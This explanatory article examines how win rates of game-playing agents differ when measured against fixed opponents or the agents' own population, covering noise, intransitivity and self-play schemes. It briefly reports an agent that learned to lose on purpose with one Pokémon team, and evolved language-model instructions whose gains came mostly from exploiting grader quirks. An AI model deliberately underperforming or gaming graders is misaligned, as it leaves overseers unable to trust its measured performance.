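# Evaluating game-playing agents by win rate against fixed opponents or against their own population

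## What does a win rate measure when the opponents are fixed, and when they come from the population?

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as checkers, backgammon or poker. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote, while others, which researchers have built since the 1950s, improve by playing. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of agents, removes those that do badly and makes altered copies of those that do well. Reinforcement learning adjusts one or a few agents based on their wins and losses. With both methods, researchers score each agent, usually by its win rate, and treat the score as a measure of strength.

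A win rate depends on the opponents as much as on the agent. The opponents can be fixed players from outside the experiment, such as a published program or a player that picks its moves at random, or they can be the other agents in the same population, which are also changing. A 70% win rate against a fixed program therefore measures something different from a 70% win rate against the rest of the population.

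### How a population gets its scores

An early experiment in Axelrod's *Evolving New Strategies* (1987) used both sorts of opponent. It evolved agents for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Each agent was a string of seventy letters, each C or D. Sixty-four letters set the agent's move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six stood in for a history when the game began.

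A run started with twenty random strings. Each agent played games of 151 moves, and its average score was its fitness, which determined how often it mated. An average agent mated once, an agent one standard deviation above the average mated twice, and an agent one standard deviation below it did not mate. Each pair of parents produced two offspring, which took part of their string from each parent, and random mutation occasionally changed a letter. The offspring replaced the old population, and the process repeated for fifty generations.

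An experimenter can keep all of this the same and change only the opponents. In forty of Axelrod's runs, the opponents were eight fixed strategies from a tournament he had held earlier. He chose those eight because a strategy's results against them accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. In ten more runs, each agent played the other nineteen members of its own population, so every change in the population also changed the test.

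*Evolutionary Computation and Games* (Lucas and Kendall, 2006) lists the choice between fixed opponents and opponents from the population first among the decisions for anyone who evolves a game strategy. In competitive coevolution, an agent's fitness comes from contests with other agents that are also evolving. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, its earlier versions or its fellow learners. *AlphaStar* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019), an essay on DeepMind's StarCraft II player, treats competitive coevolution as a superset of self-play because it can test an agent against a whole population as well as against the agent's own predecessors.

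Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved the 5,046 weights of a neural network rather than a string of letters. The network judges checkers positions for a search program. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026), every agent is the same language model with a different system prompt (its standing instructions), and the prompts evolve.

### Two averages from one table

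Suppose every agent in a population plays every other, and each also plays a few outside programs. The results form a payoff matrix, a table with one row per agent and one column per opponent. Each cell holds the row agent's expected score against the column opponent, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) computes win rates this way, as wins plus half the ties, divided by all games. It also has the players swap roles and play equally many games in each, so that the advantage of moving first cancels.

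Chong and colleagues give a formula for each kind of score. They write *m*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) for a cell of the table, the expected score of agent *i* against agent *j*. In-population fitness, φ (phi), is an agent's average over opponents from the current population:

$$\phi_i(P_t) = \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{a_j \in O_i} m(a_i, a_j)$$

Here *P*ₜ is the population at generation *t*, and *O*ᵢ is a random sample of fixed size from that population, leaving out agent *i* itself. The other score, θ (theta), is the agent's average over a panel *B* that the experimenter picks at the start and never touches again:

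$$\theta_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} m(a_i, b)$$

Both formulas average along the same row of the table, but over different columns. The columns for θ are fixed, while those for φ are the population itself, and evolution adds and deletes some of them every generation. An agent that does not change therefore keeps the same θ, apart from sampling noise, but its φ can rise or fall as the other agents change. Luke's textbook *Essentials of Metaheuristics* (2009) describes a hypothetical agent moved from generation 0 to generation 100. Its fitness was decent among the awful players of its own generation, but would be terrible among their descendants.

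Luke calls these relative and absolute fitness. Other authors write "subjective" and "objective" fitness, and *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) treats the subjective score as an over- or underestimate of the objective one. The word "objective" fits artificial problems in which every candidate has a known true value, but it overstates what a win rate against a fixed panel measures, because somebody chose the panel and a different one would have given different numbers.

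### Selecting survivors and reporting strength

An experimenter can use a score to select which agents survive and to report how good they are. Luke calls the score used for selection internal fitness and the score used to gauge progress external fitness. A training opponent is one whose results influence which agents survive or how they learn. A test opponent is one that the experimenter uses to report strength, and a held-out opponent is a test opponent that had no influence on training or selection. The experimenter can use either fixed opponents or the population as training opponents, and either as test opponents, which gives four combinations.

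Many experimenters select agents by their results within the population but report their results against fixed opponents. Pollack and Blair (1996) trained a backgammon player by letting it play against itself and plotted its losses to Pubeval, a strong public program. The player lost every game at first and about 67% by generation 20,000. Zhang and colleagues train a language model by self-play and report its results against a random mover, a search program and two OpenAI models. Chellapilla and Fogel took agents from the current generation to a public checkers site and watched their ranking. According to Luke, the human visitors finished games they were winning but dropped out of games they were losing, so the researchers could not collect enough of the program's wins. He says they got complete games once the program played under the persona of a 24-year-old woman, Blondie24.

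In other work, the same fixed opponents are used both to train or select agents and to evaluate them. In Axelrod's forty runs, the eight strategies used to select parents were also used to measure success. *PyTAG* (2024), which describes a framework for reinforcement learning on tabletop games, lists results for its early agents beside newer ones and notes that each early agent was tested against the opponent it had trained against. Azaria and Sipper (2005) compared two ways of selecting backgammon agents, by play against a fixed outside teacher and by play against each other, and used Pubeval as the benchmark for their best programs.

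An experimenter can also select and report inside the population, as when someone measures progress from a self-play training curve. The remaining combination is to evolve agents against a fixed opponent and then let the survivors play one another. Axelrod reasoned along these lines about eleven of his forty runs, in which the typical agent scored higher than TIT FOR TAT, the tournament winner, by exploiting one of the eight fixed strategies while doing worse against two others. He pointed out that if strategies that did badly could become rarer, the exploited one would do so and the exploiters would lose their advantage.

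External fitness can end up being used to select agents as well as to measure them. In Luke's outline of a coevolutionary algorithm, the program selects parents by internal fitness, but it also records the best agent so far by external fitness and returns that agent at the end. Because results against the test opponents determine which agent is returned, those opponents are no longer held out, even though they never affected which agents became parents.

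### Why the population's average is stuck at 50%

Take a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game) and in which neither seat has an advantage, or the players swap seats. When *i* plays *j*, the two scores add up to one:

$$m(a_i, a_j) + m(a_j, a_i) = 1$$

A draw gives each side a half, so the sum still holds. Now let all *N* agents play each other once. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair hands out exactly one point. Share those points among *N* agents with *N* − 1 games apiece, and the average score per game is

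$$\frac{N(N-1)/2}{N(N-1)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The average win rate within a population does not depend on the players' skill. If ten beginners each play one another once, they share 45 points over 45 games, an average of 4.5 each out of a possible nine, or 50%. Ten grandmasters would also average 50%. If evolution turned the beginners into grandmasters, the average in-population win rate would stay at 50% throughout.

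The individual scores still differ, which is all selection requires. An agent that wins 80% of its games is beating its current rivals and should be selected to reproduce. But if the best score in the population climbs from 60% to 80% over a run, only the gap between the best agent and the rest has grown, and that may be because the rest got worse.

The identity that the population's average win rate is 50% holds exactly when everyone plays equally many games, each result counts for both players, and a draw counts as half a win. If each agent samples its own random opponents, as in the formula for φ, the average fluctuates around 50% with no tendency to rise. *PyTAG* reports that in Tic-Tac-Toe the self-play win rate fell to near zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw that game. Counting only wins would have made this improvement look like a collapse. The framework's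 default reward also breaks the identity, but in the other direction. It gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, so the two players' rewards add up to 1 in a drawn game and 0 in a decisive one, and the population's average reward rises as draws become more common.

Measured win rates behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In most of the PyTAG games the learner's self-play win rate stayed close to 50%, and the developers write that it gives little insight into how the agents are improving. The identity does not strictly cover their set-up, because the learner played saved earlier versions of itself and would have beaten them more often than not if it had improved quickly enough, but that mostly did not happen. Zhang and colleagues tested an untrained model that scored nearly 50% against itself, though it could barely outplay a random mover, against which it scored 56.59%. Its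 score against a search program fell from 35.24% to 5.40% as they raised the program's budget from 5 simulations to 1,000.

In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that if an agent never faced its own team in self-play training, it could learn to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other. Because the agent plays both sides of every game, its average win rate stays at 50% even when it does this.

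In games that are not zero-sum, a population's average score can change. In Axelrod's ten runs with an evolving population, average scores first fell, as defectors did well against partners that did not respond to anything. After ten or twenty generations, scores began to rise again as agents that returned cooperation met one another and spread. Chong and colleagues write that the mean of φ stays the same if every agent improves, which is strictly true only when the points in each match add up to a constant. In their own bargaining game, both sides score zero if they fail to agree, so a population could raise its average by closing more deals. Even then, the average measures how well members do with one another, and is little guide to how they would do against outside opponents.

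### Three agents that beat each other in a circle

This invented example shows the difference between the two scores. Agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Results that form a circle like this are called intransitive. Against a fixed opponent, F, A scores 90%, B 80% and C 60%. Each agent scores 50% against a copy of itself.

| Row agent's score | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs F |
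|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

If a population contains one copy of each agent and they all play each other, A wins 70% of its games against B and 30% against C, for an average of 50%. B and C also average 50%. All three have the same in-population fitness, so selection has no basis for favoring any of them, even though their win rates against F clearly differ.

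B's score against the population can change even when B does not. If its two rivals are both copies of A, B scores 30% and is the obvious candidate for removal. If they are both copies of C, B scores 70% and is the best agent in the population. B scores 80% against F in either case. The population averages are as follows.

| Population | B's in-population score | Average in-population score | Average score against F |
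|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 50% | 76.7% |
| B, A, A | 30% | 50% | 86.7% |
| B, C, C | 70% | 50% | 66.7% |

The average score against F differs by twenty points between the last two populations, but the average in-population score is 50% in both. Duplicates similarly distort rating systems. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that many copies of an agent you beat will inflate your rating under Elo, the chess rating system.

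The fixed score also fails to show how the agents do against each other. C wins 70% of its games against A, even though A scores 90% against F and C only 60%. The scores against F are compatible with any pattern of results among the three agents. If every result in the circle were reversed, so that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, they would still be 90, 80 and 60.

A larger panel helps only to the extent that its members happen to expose the weakness. If C joins F on the panel, A averages 60%, B 75% and C 55%, so B now comes first although no agent has changed. To learn who beats whom, the experimenter has to look at the cells of the table before averaging them, and each cell takes games to fill. Luke counts *N*(*N* − 1)/2 matches for a full round robin and *N*/2 if each agent plays once, or 4,950 and 50 for a hundred agents.

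Circles like this occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss three Go players: a version of AlphaGo with its value network (which estimates who is winning), a version with its policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. If these three make up the population, the average win rate against the other two is 55% for the value version, 65% for the policy version and 30% for Zen. The policy version has the highest average even though it loses 70% of its games against the value version.

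How much this matters depends on the game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) defines a purely cyclic game as one where each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, as they do for A, B and C among themselves. Self-play relies on the opposite assumption, that an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. Most games seem to lie in between. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as a top whose height represents strength and whose width at each height represents how much players of that strength beat one another in cycles. They found this shape in the nine two-player games they examined. In the invented example, F measures something like the height but cannot measure the width.

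### Why anyone would score agents against each other

In-population fitness is popular despite its weaknesses as a measure because nobody has to supply a good player. Lucas and Kendall list this as the attraction of coevolution. *Absolute or Relative Fitness*, a page from a project that evolved players of the arcade game Tron, extends the argument to problems whose answer the researchers themselves do not know. But using in-population fitness made it hard for the Tron group to measure progress. They had to rely on how long games lasted, assuming that good players survive longer, and on results against a human or a chosen program, and they called all of these measures inconclusive.

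Sometimes no suitable outside opponent exists. Balduzzi and colleagues note that once self-play has carried agents far beyond human level, they can only really play each other. An expert opponent is also little use to a population of beginners. Luke describes a hand-built poker "guru" that beats every random agent on every hand, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. A panel of players graded from very stupid up to the guru would solve this, but Luke asks why anyone able to write all those players would need evolution to find another. If the beginners play each other instead, one of them has to win each hand, so selection can favor some over others from the first generation.

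## How does the strength of a fixed opponent steer evolution?

A fixed opponent can be too weak or too strong to guide selection. A player that moves at random stops being useful once every agent beats it, just as Luke's poker guru is not useful because it is too strong.

Mutation makes some agents slightly better than their parents and others slightly worse. The algorithm keeps the agents with the highest win rates, but each agent plays the opponent a limited number of times, so its win rate reflects luck as well as skill. If luck affects win rates more than differences in skill do, the algorithm mostly keeps lucky agents, and the population drifts instead of improving.

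Lucas and Kendall warned in 2006 that if the opponent is too strong or too weak, randomly constructed agents end up in regions with "insufficient gradient", where a small change to an agent makes no visible difference to its score. *Evolving Evaluation Functions for Collectible Card Game AI* (2021), on the card game Legends of Code and Magic, also predicts fast stagnation at both extremes.

If every agent loses every game against the fixed opponent, stricter selection does not help. In tournament selection, the algorithm picks a few agents at random and lets the highest scorer reproduce. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (1995), model how selection pressure rises with the number of agents in each tournament. But when all the agents have the same score, the winner is random however many take part.

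### How much of a win rate is luck

If an agent wins each game with probability *p*, and the games are independent, its measured win rate over *n* games has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent that wins half its games, the standard error of the measured win rate is 11 percentage points after 20 games, 5 after 100 and 1.6 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

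*Efficient Evolutionary Methods for Game Agent Optimisation* (2019) tested all 288 settings of one agent in 100 games each against a fixed opponent. The best setting averaged 0.6, clearly better than the worst ones, but some settings were too close to tell apart, and the apparent winner could change from run to run. At a true win rate of 60%, the standard error after 100 games is 4.9 percentage points.

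Draws reduce the error. If an agent averages a score of *s* per game and draws a share *D* of its games, the variance per game is *s*(1 − *s*) − *D*/4, compared with *s*(1 − *s*) without draws. *Fishtest Mathematics*, which documents how developers test changes to the chess engine Stockfish, states its thresholds in "normalized Elo" so that the expected length of a test does not depend on how often the engines draw.

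### What a small improvement is worth

The usual way to relate strength to win rate is the logistic model behind Elo ratings. If an agent's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, its expected score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Differentiating this gives the change in win rate per rating point:

$$\frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose a mutation makes an agent δ rating points stronger. Its win rate rises by about δ times this slope. To detect the change, the experimenter plays *n* games with the parent and *n* with the mutant, and the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing the gain by the error gives

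$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{2}}$$

An improvement is harder to detect against a very weak opponent. The results are less noisy because the agent wins nearly every game, but the improvement also raises the win rate *p* by less. This gain shrinks in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), while the noise shrinks only in proportion to its square root. To keep the ratio of gain to noise constant, the number of games *n* has to grow as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is smallest at a win rate of 50%. It also has to grow as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the improvement, so an improvement half as large takes four times as many games to detect.

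The table applies this to a 50-point improvement. The last column uses the sample-size formula from *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Opponent | Parent's win rate | Mutant's win rate | Games per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the parent | 50.0% | 57.1% | 760 |
| 200 points weaker | 76.0% | 80.8% | 1,120 |
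| 400 points weaker | 90.9% | 93.0% | 2,590 |
| 600 points weaker | 96.9% | 97.7% | 7,330 |
| 800 points weaker | 99.0% | 99.3% | 22,300 |

Against an opponent 600 points weaker, the slope formula predicts that 8.4 times as many games are needed as against an equal opponent. The table shows nearly ten times as many, because the improvement moves the mutant further along the flat part of the curve. Against an opponent 600 points stronger, about 5,600 games are needed, or a little over seven times as many, because the improvement moves the mutant's win rate toward 50%.

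Even in the top row, a population of 100 agents would need 76,000 games per generation. Evolution can work with fewer because it does not require certainty about each agent, and a small bias toward better agents can add up over many generations. With 20 games each and ties broken at random, the mutant outranks its parent about two times in three if the opponent is equal to the parent. If the opponent is 600 points weaker, their scores are tied in 44% of comparisons, and the mutant outranks its parent 55% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

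Zeng and colleagues found selection this close to chance outside games, in methods that evolve the written instructions of language-model agents that carry out computing tasks. Selecting by one trial run picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, and two published selection methods, using two runs per candidate, did so 48.6% of the time. A pool of candidates in the same study did contain real improvements, of a little over three percentage points after the researchers allowed for luck.

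Noise does not always do this much damage. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods can succeed even when a constant fraction of evaluations are wrong, provided they never re-evaluate a parent. Re-evaluation can give a good parent a bad score, and near the optimum there are always worse offspring to replace it. This favors fixed opponents, because a parent's old score against them stays valid, whereas its score against the population goes out of date as the population changes. But the result applies to scores that are often right, so it does not help when every agent has the same score.

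Chess programmers avoid most of the problem by having the new version of an engine play the old one. The two are nearly equal in strength, and the experimenter has to estimate only one win rate and compare it with 50%. Detecting an improvement of 50 rating points this way takes about 380 games, a quarter of the number needed for two separate matches against an equally strong third player. Real improvements are usually smaller. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, gives an example of a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. That test took 4,186 games to accept a change worth 13.9 ± 7.6 rating points. However, a version that beats its predecessor may do worse against other opponents.

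### The opponent also determines what counts as an improvement

The logistic model gives each player a single number, so it leaves out playing style, which can make equally strong opponents select for different agents. The agents A, B and C from the previous section are equally strong on average, but they beat one another in a circle. If an experimenter uses A as the fixed opponent, selection favors C, which wins 70% of its games against A. Selection favors A if the opponent is B, and B if the opponent is C.

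Noise makes this worse. Suppose a fixed opponent always falls for the same trap. One mutation sets the trap, which raises the win rate against this opponent by 20 points but lowers it by a few points against everyone else. Another improves play generally and adds 3 points against any opponent. The number of games needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting the trap's benefit takes about 1/44 as many games. A selection process too noisy to find the general improvement can therefore easily find the trap. Axelrod's eleven runs that overtook TIT FOR TAT likewise did so by exploiting one of the eight fixed strategies.

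Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern when they audited large gains reported for evolved instructions. In 27 cases where a method had gained more than 3 percentage points, they added a single sentence to the unevolved agent and recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a quirk in the benchmark, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they repaired the graders and rescored the same evolved instructions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

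A fixed opponent also limits which positions a learner sees. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game in which an average player wins 25% of the time. An agent trained only against a rule-based bot called Smart won 37.8% of its games against three copies of Smart. An agent trained by self-play won 43.5% against the same bot, which it had not played in training. Patwa suggests that games against Smart, which always plays the same way in the same position, covered only a small part of what can happen in Big 2.

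That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. The agent learned from all four seats in self-play but from only one against Smart, so it learned from far fewer decisions there in the same number of games. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so the standard error of the gap, about 2.2 points with 1,000 test games for each figure, does not include variation between runs.

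### Opponents that keep pace

Lucas and Kendall suggest making a strong fixed player choose random moves just often enough to give a member of the current population an even chance of winning. This keeps *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the member's chance of winning, near its maximum. As the population improves, the experimenter lowers the rate of random moves, so the opponent is no longer fixed and win rates from different generations measure performance against different opponents. Random blunders also differ from a weaker player's mistakes, and agents may learn to wait for moves that no real opponent would make.

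Another option is to replace the opponent when it becomes too easy. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote search programs for many games. The programs first played standard bots. When the programs stopped improving against the current opponent in a game, the best one played a confirmation tournament and then became the next fixed opponent. The system ranked programs only against others that had faced the same opponent.

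Li and colleagues also express a search method's gain as a share of the room left below a perfect score, so that hard and easy games count equally. This rescaling doesn't make a gain against an easy opponent any easier to distinguish from sampling error. Against the opponent 600 points weaker in the table, the mutant's gain of 0.75 percentage points becomes 24% of the remaining room, but the sampling error grows by the same factor.

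Self-play needs no schedule of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as a natural curriculum, since an agent and its copy are always equally skilled. Their win rates therefore average 50%, which makes in-population scores useless for tracking progress but is also the rate at which a game gives selection the most information.

Training against another learner can start slowly, because neither player knows anything. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017) compared a Pong agent trained this way with one trained against the game's built-in opponent. The agent trained against the built-in opponent was ahead early on, because it had faced a competent player from the beginning. After 50 rounds of training, it was losing by an average of 21 points to 2.

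### Prioritized fictitious self-play

An agent that plays only its latest self can forget how to beat earlier versions. In fictitious self-play, it plays all its earlier versions equally often. This wastes games, because most of those versions are soon too weak to be informative. DeepMind introduced a weighted version, prioritized fictitious self-play, for its StarCraft II player AlphaStar, which trained in a league of current agents and frozen copies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the probability that agent *A* plays frozen opponent *B* from a set 𝒞 of candidates:

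$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(x_C)}$$

Here *x*_B is *A*'s estimated chance of beating *B*, and *f* is a weighting function. The choice *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) gives the most weight to opponents of about *A*'s own strength. One reason to use it is that, as derived above, *x*(1 − *x*) is also proportional to the information a single game provides about a small improvement.

AlphaStar's default, however, was (1 − *x*) raised to a power, which favors the opponents that *A* finds hardest. An agent maximizing its average win rate can ignore a rare strategy that beats it, so DeepMind made agents meet such strategies often enough that they had to learn an answer. An agent trained this way may spend its games losing to opponents far above its level, so the league used *x*(1 − *x*) for struggling main agents and for "main exploiters", agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

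This invented example shows how a learner would divide its games among five earlier agents.

| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | Share under *x*(1 − *x*) | Share under (1 − *x*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 13.8% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 32.3% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 38.5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 13.8% | 69.8% |

The last column is the weighting that Gavin and Bronz (2026) used in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to train drones to chase and evade each other. Half of the games followed this weighting, and the rest were against the latest opponent.

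The learner's win rates are estimates. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) calculates them from the last 32 games against each opponent, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points near 50%. An error of that size hardly changes the weight *x*(1 − *x*), because the curve is flat at the top. An opponent with a measured win rate of 41% still gets 97% of the maximum weight. Errors near 0 or 1 are more serious. If a learner wins all of its first few games against an opponent, the raw weight is zero and the two would never play each other again. The system avoids this by starting each estimate from a neutral prior and spreading 10% of the selection probability evenly over all opponents. It also includes games against scripted bots, whose mix changes over five phases according to a timetable rather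 than the agent's results.

There is less evidence that the weighting itself makes agents stronger. *Syllabus* (2024) compared plain, fictitious and prioritized self-play in a laser-tag game and found no difference in win rate against a random agent. Its developers thought longer training might be needed, because the agent saved a copy of itself only every 800 updates in a run of 4,000. The random agent was also a poor test opponent, because agents that easily beat it will have nearly the same win rate even if some are stronger than others.

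### When there is no even match

Prioritized self-play can only choose among the opponents in its pool, which can all become too weak if the learner improves faster than they do. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this problem. If a learner wins 97% of its games against each of ten opponents, each gets 10% of the games, as if there were no weighting. In the Exploding Kittens league in *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), the *x*(1 − *x*) rule favored even games, but training win rates ended between 66% and 82%, partly because the learner always had the advantage of moving first.

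A pool can also be too strong. When AlphaStar's main exploiters had less than a 20% chance of beating the current main agent, they trained instead against earlier versions of the main agents, which the league had kept. A beginner training against a single expert has no weaker opponent to switch to.

An equally strong opponent doesn't help distinguish players if every game is a draw, as happens between competent Tic-Tac-Toe players. A finer score can sometimes separate players with the same results. Gavin and Bronz score a capture by how quickly the pursuers make it, so evaders that are always caught can still be ranked by how long they last.

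When the two sides of a game have different tasks, one task may be easier. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), give the example of pursuit and evasion, where evading is often easier at first. If every evader escapes every pursuer, all evaders have the same fitness, and so do all pursuers. Selection then stops on both sides, and the populations drift until a chance mutation makes the contest close again.

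They demonstrated this with two populations of 25 strings, each made of 100 zeros and ones. A string won a contest if it had more ones than its opponent, and mutation was biased toward ones in the first population. In a typical run, the first population won every contest from about generation 250 to generation 500. During that time, the number of ones in each population fell back to the level that mutation alone would produce.

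Their remedy was to stop rewarding the favored side for winning too much. They divided each of its members' scores by the best score in that generation to get *x*, and set its fitness to

$$f(x, \lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

This is highest at *x* = λ. With λ = 0.75, the fittest member wins three-quarters as often as the best, so opponents that sometimes lose survive, and selection can then act on differences in wins within the weaker side. In the example run, both populations stayed in contention throughout and reached higher levels than before. When λ was too low, the contests stayed close but both populations tended to stall at a mediocre level, because selection did too little to favor winning more often.

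## Which training opponent produced the stronger players?

The calculations in the previous section favor training opponents of about the learner's own strength, which a population supplies automatically. Experiments are needed to show whether training against one also produces stronger players. A clean experiment would change only the training opponent, give every scheme the same number of games, repeat each run several times, and test the finished agents against players that none of them had met. None of the comparisons below does all of this, though one on a card game comes fairly close.

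### Three ways to evolve a card player

In Legends of Code and Magic, two players each draft a 30-card deck and then battle until one runs out of health. In *Evolving Evaluation Functions for Collectible Card Game AI* (2021), Radosław Miernik and Jakub Kowalski evolved the function that an agent uses to rate cards and positions, trying three kinds of genome. The linear genome is a list of 20 weights, 12 for features of the position, such as each player's health, and 8 for features of a card, such as its attack value. The binary-tree genome is a formula that combines the same features two at a time by adding, subtracting, multiplying, or taking the larger or smaller. The general-tree genome can combine any number of features in one step. Trees can express everything the linear genome can and much more, so evolution has a larger space to search with them.

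Miernik and Kowalski evolved each genome in three ways. In the in-population scheme, which they call progressive, each of 50 agents played all the others. In the weak-opponent scheme, fitness was the win rate against a simple baseline program that drafts the creature with the highest attack and attacks the opposing player first. The strong-opponent scheme instead used an agent from their own earlier runs as the opponent.

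Each agent played 9,800 games per generation in the in-population scheme and 10,000 in the other two. If the games are independent, the standard error of a win rate is about half a percentage point, so luck influenced selection much less here than in the previous section's examples.

The evolved agents then entered a tournament with two baseline programs, one of them the weak training opponent, and four entries from a 2020 competition. These are their average win rates against the whole field, from Miernik and Kowalski's tables.

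| Genome | Trained against the weak program | Trained against the strong agent | Trained within the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.9% | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| Binary tree | 33.8% | 45.1% | 45.5% |
| General tree | 36.2% | 44.8% | 45.6% |

Training against the weak program gave the worst result with every genome. Training within the population beat training against the strong agent by about six points for the linear genome, but by less than one point for either kind of tree. The genome also mattered as much as the opponent, since linear agents trained against the strong agent did better than trees trained within the population.

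The trees had probably not finished improving. Miernik and Kowalski also took linear agents from the in-population runs, rewrote their weights as trees, and evolved them further. These trees averaged 60.2%, compared with 58.0% for linear agents given the same second round of evolution. Trees can therefore score much higher than 45%, and 50 generations from a random start may have been too few to show which opponent produces stronger ones.

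### Beating one opponent and losing to the rest

The evolved binary trees trained against the weak program beat it in 82.9% of games. But they did worse than the weak program against the other players in the tournament, averaging 33.8% to its 42.8%.

Selection favored whatever beat this one weak program. The three genomes finished with win rates of 56% to 83% against it, which left room to distinguish better agents from worse ones. The earlier result is therefore not explained by the usual problem with weak opponents, which is that nearly every agent beats them and win rates no longer separate the agents.

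The Elo model gives a rough idea of how specialized the agents became. If strength were a single number, the odds of winning would multiply. Write *A* for the agent, *T* for its training opponent and *F* for the field, treated as one average player:

$$\frac{p_{AF}}{1-p_{AF}} = \frac{p_{AT}}{1-p_{AT}} \times \frac{p_{TF}}{1-p_{TF}}$$

The binary trees' odds against the weak program are 0.829/0.171, or 4.85, and the weak program's odds against the field are 0.428/0.572, or 0.75. Multiplying the two gives 3.63, which corresponds to a win rate of 78% against the field. The next table shows the same calculation for all six sets of agents trained against a fixed opponent.

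| Training opponent | Genome | Score against it | Expected tournament average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak program | Linear | 65.9% | 59% | 42.9% |
| Weak program | Binary tree | 82.9% | 78% | 33.8% |
| Weak program | General tree | 56.0% | 49% | 36.2% |
| Strong agent | Linear | 38.8% | 52% | 48.9% |
| Strong agent | Binary tree | 34.1% | 47% | 45.1% |
| Strong agent | General tree | 36.7% | 49% | 44.8% |

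The agents trained against the weak program fell short of their expected averages by 13 to 45 points, and those trained against the strong agent by only 2 to 5. Treating a mixed field as one player is crude, but it would not produce an error of 45 points.

Miernik and Kowalski did not analyze how the binary trees played, so we don't know what the trees had learned. The weak program has rigid habits, and an agent could tune both its draft and its attacks to them. The standard deviation of the binary trees' scores against it was 2.7 points, compared with 8 to 10 for the other genomes, which suggests that the binary trees all found much the same advantage.

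### Champions against their own ancestors

Miernik and Kowalski also tested whether the agents improved during a run by having the best agent of each generation play the best agent of every other generation in that run. They plotted the row agent's win rate in a heatmap with one row and one column per generation. If the agents keep improving, later ones beat earlier ones, and the cells below the diagonal show high win rates.

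The triangle appeared with all three genomes in the in-population runs. In the fixed-opponent runs, it was faint with the linear genome, and the pattern was closer to random with the trees. The heatmaps for the weak opponent also had stripes of heavy losses, where the champions of several consecutive generations were much worse than those just before and after.

The trees trained against the strong agent finished the tournament within a point of the in-population trees. The heatmaps had shown steady improvement for the in-population trees but no clear progress for those trained against the strong agent.

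The heatmap is a poor way to compare the training schemes because it measures results against an agent's own ancestors, which is nearly what in-population selection rewards. In these runs the five best agents passed unchanged into the next generation, so a new champion had to outscore recent champions in a population that still contained them. An agent with a fixed opponent never plays its ancestors during training, so it can replace a champion by winning slightly more often against the strong agent it trains against, even if it would lose to that champion.

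### Weak points of the card-game study

Miernik and Kowalski made the strong opponent themselves by the two-stage process described above, starting from a linear agent that evolved within a population. An experimenter without a good player would have had to do in-population evolution first to use this scheme. The comparison also does not show how well a strong player from elsewhere would have worked.

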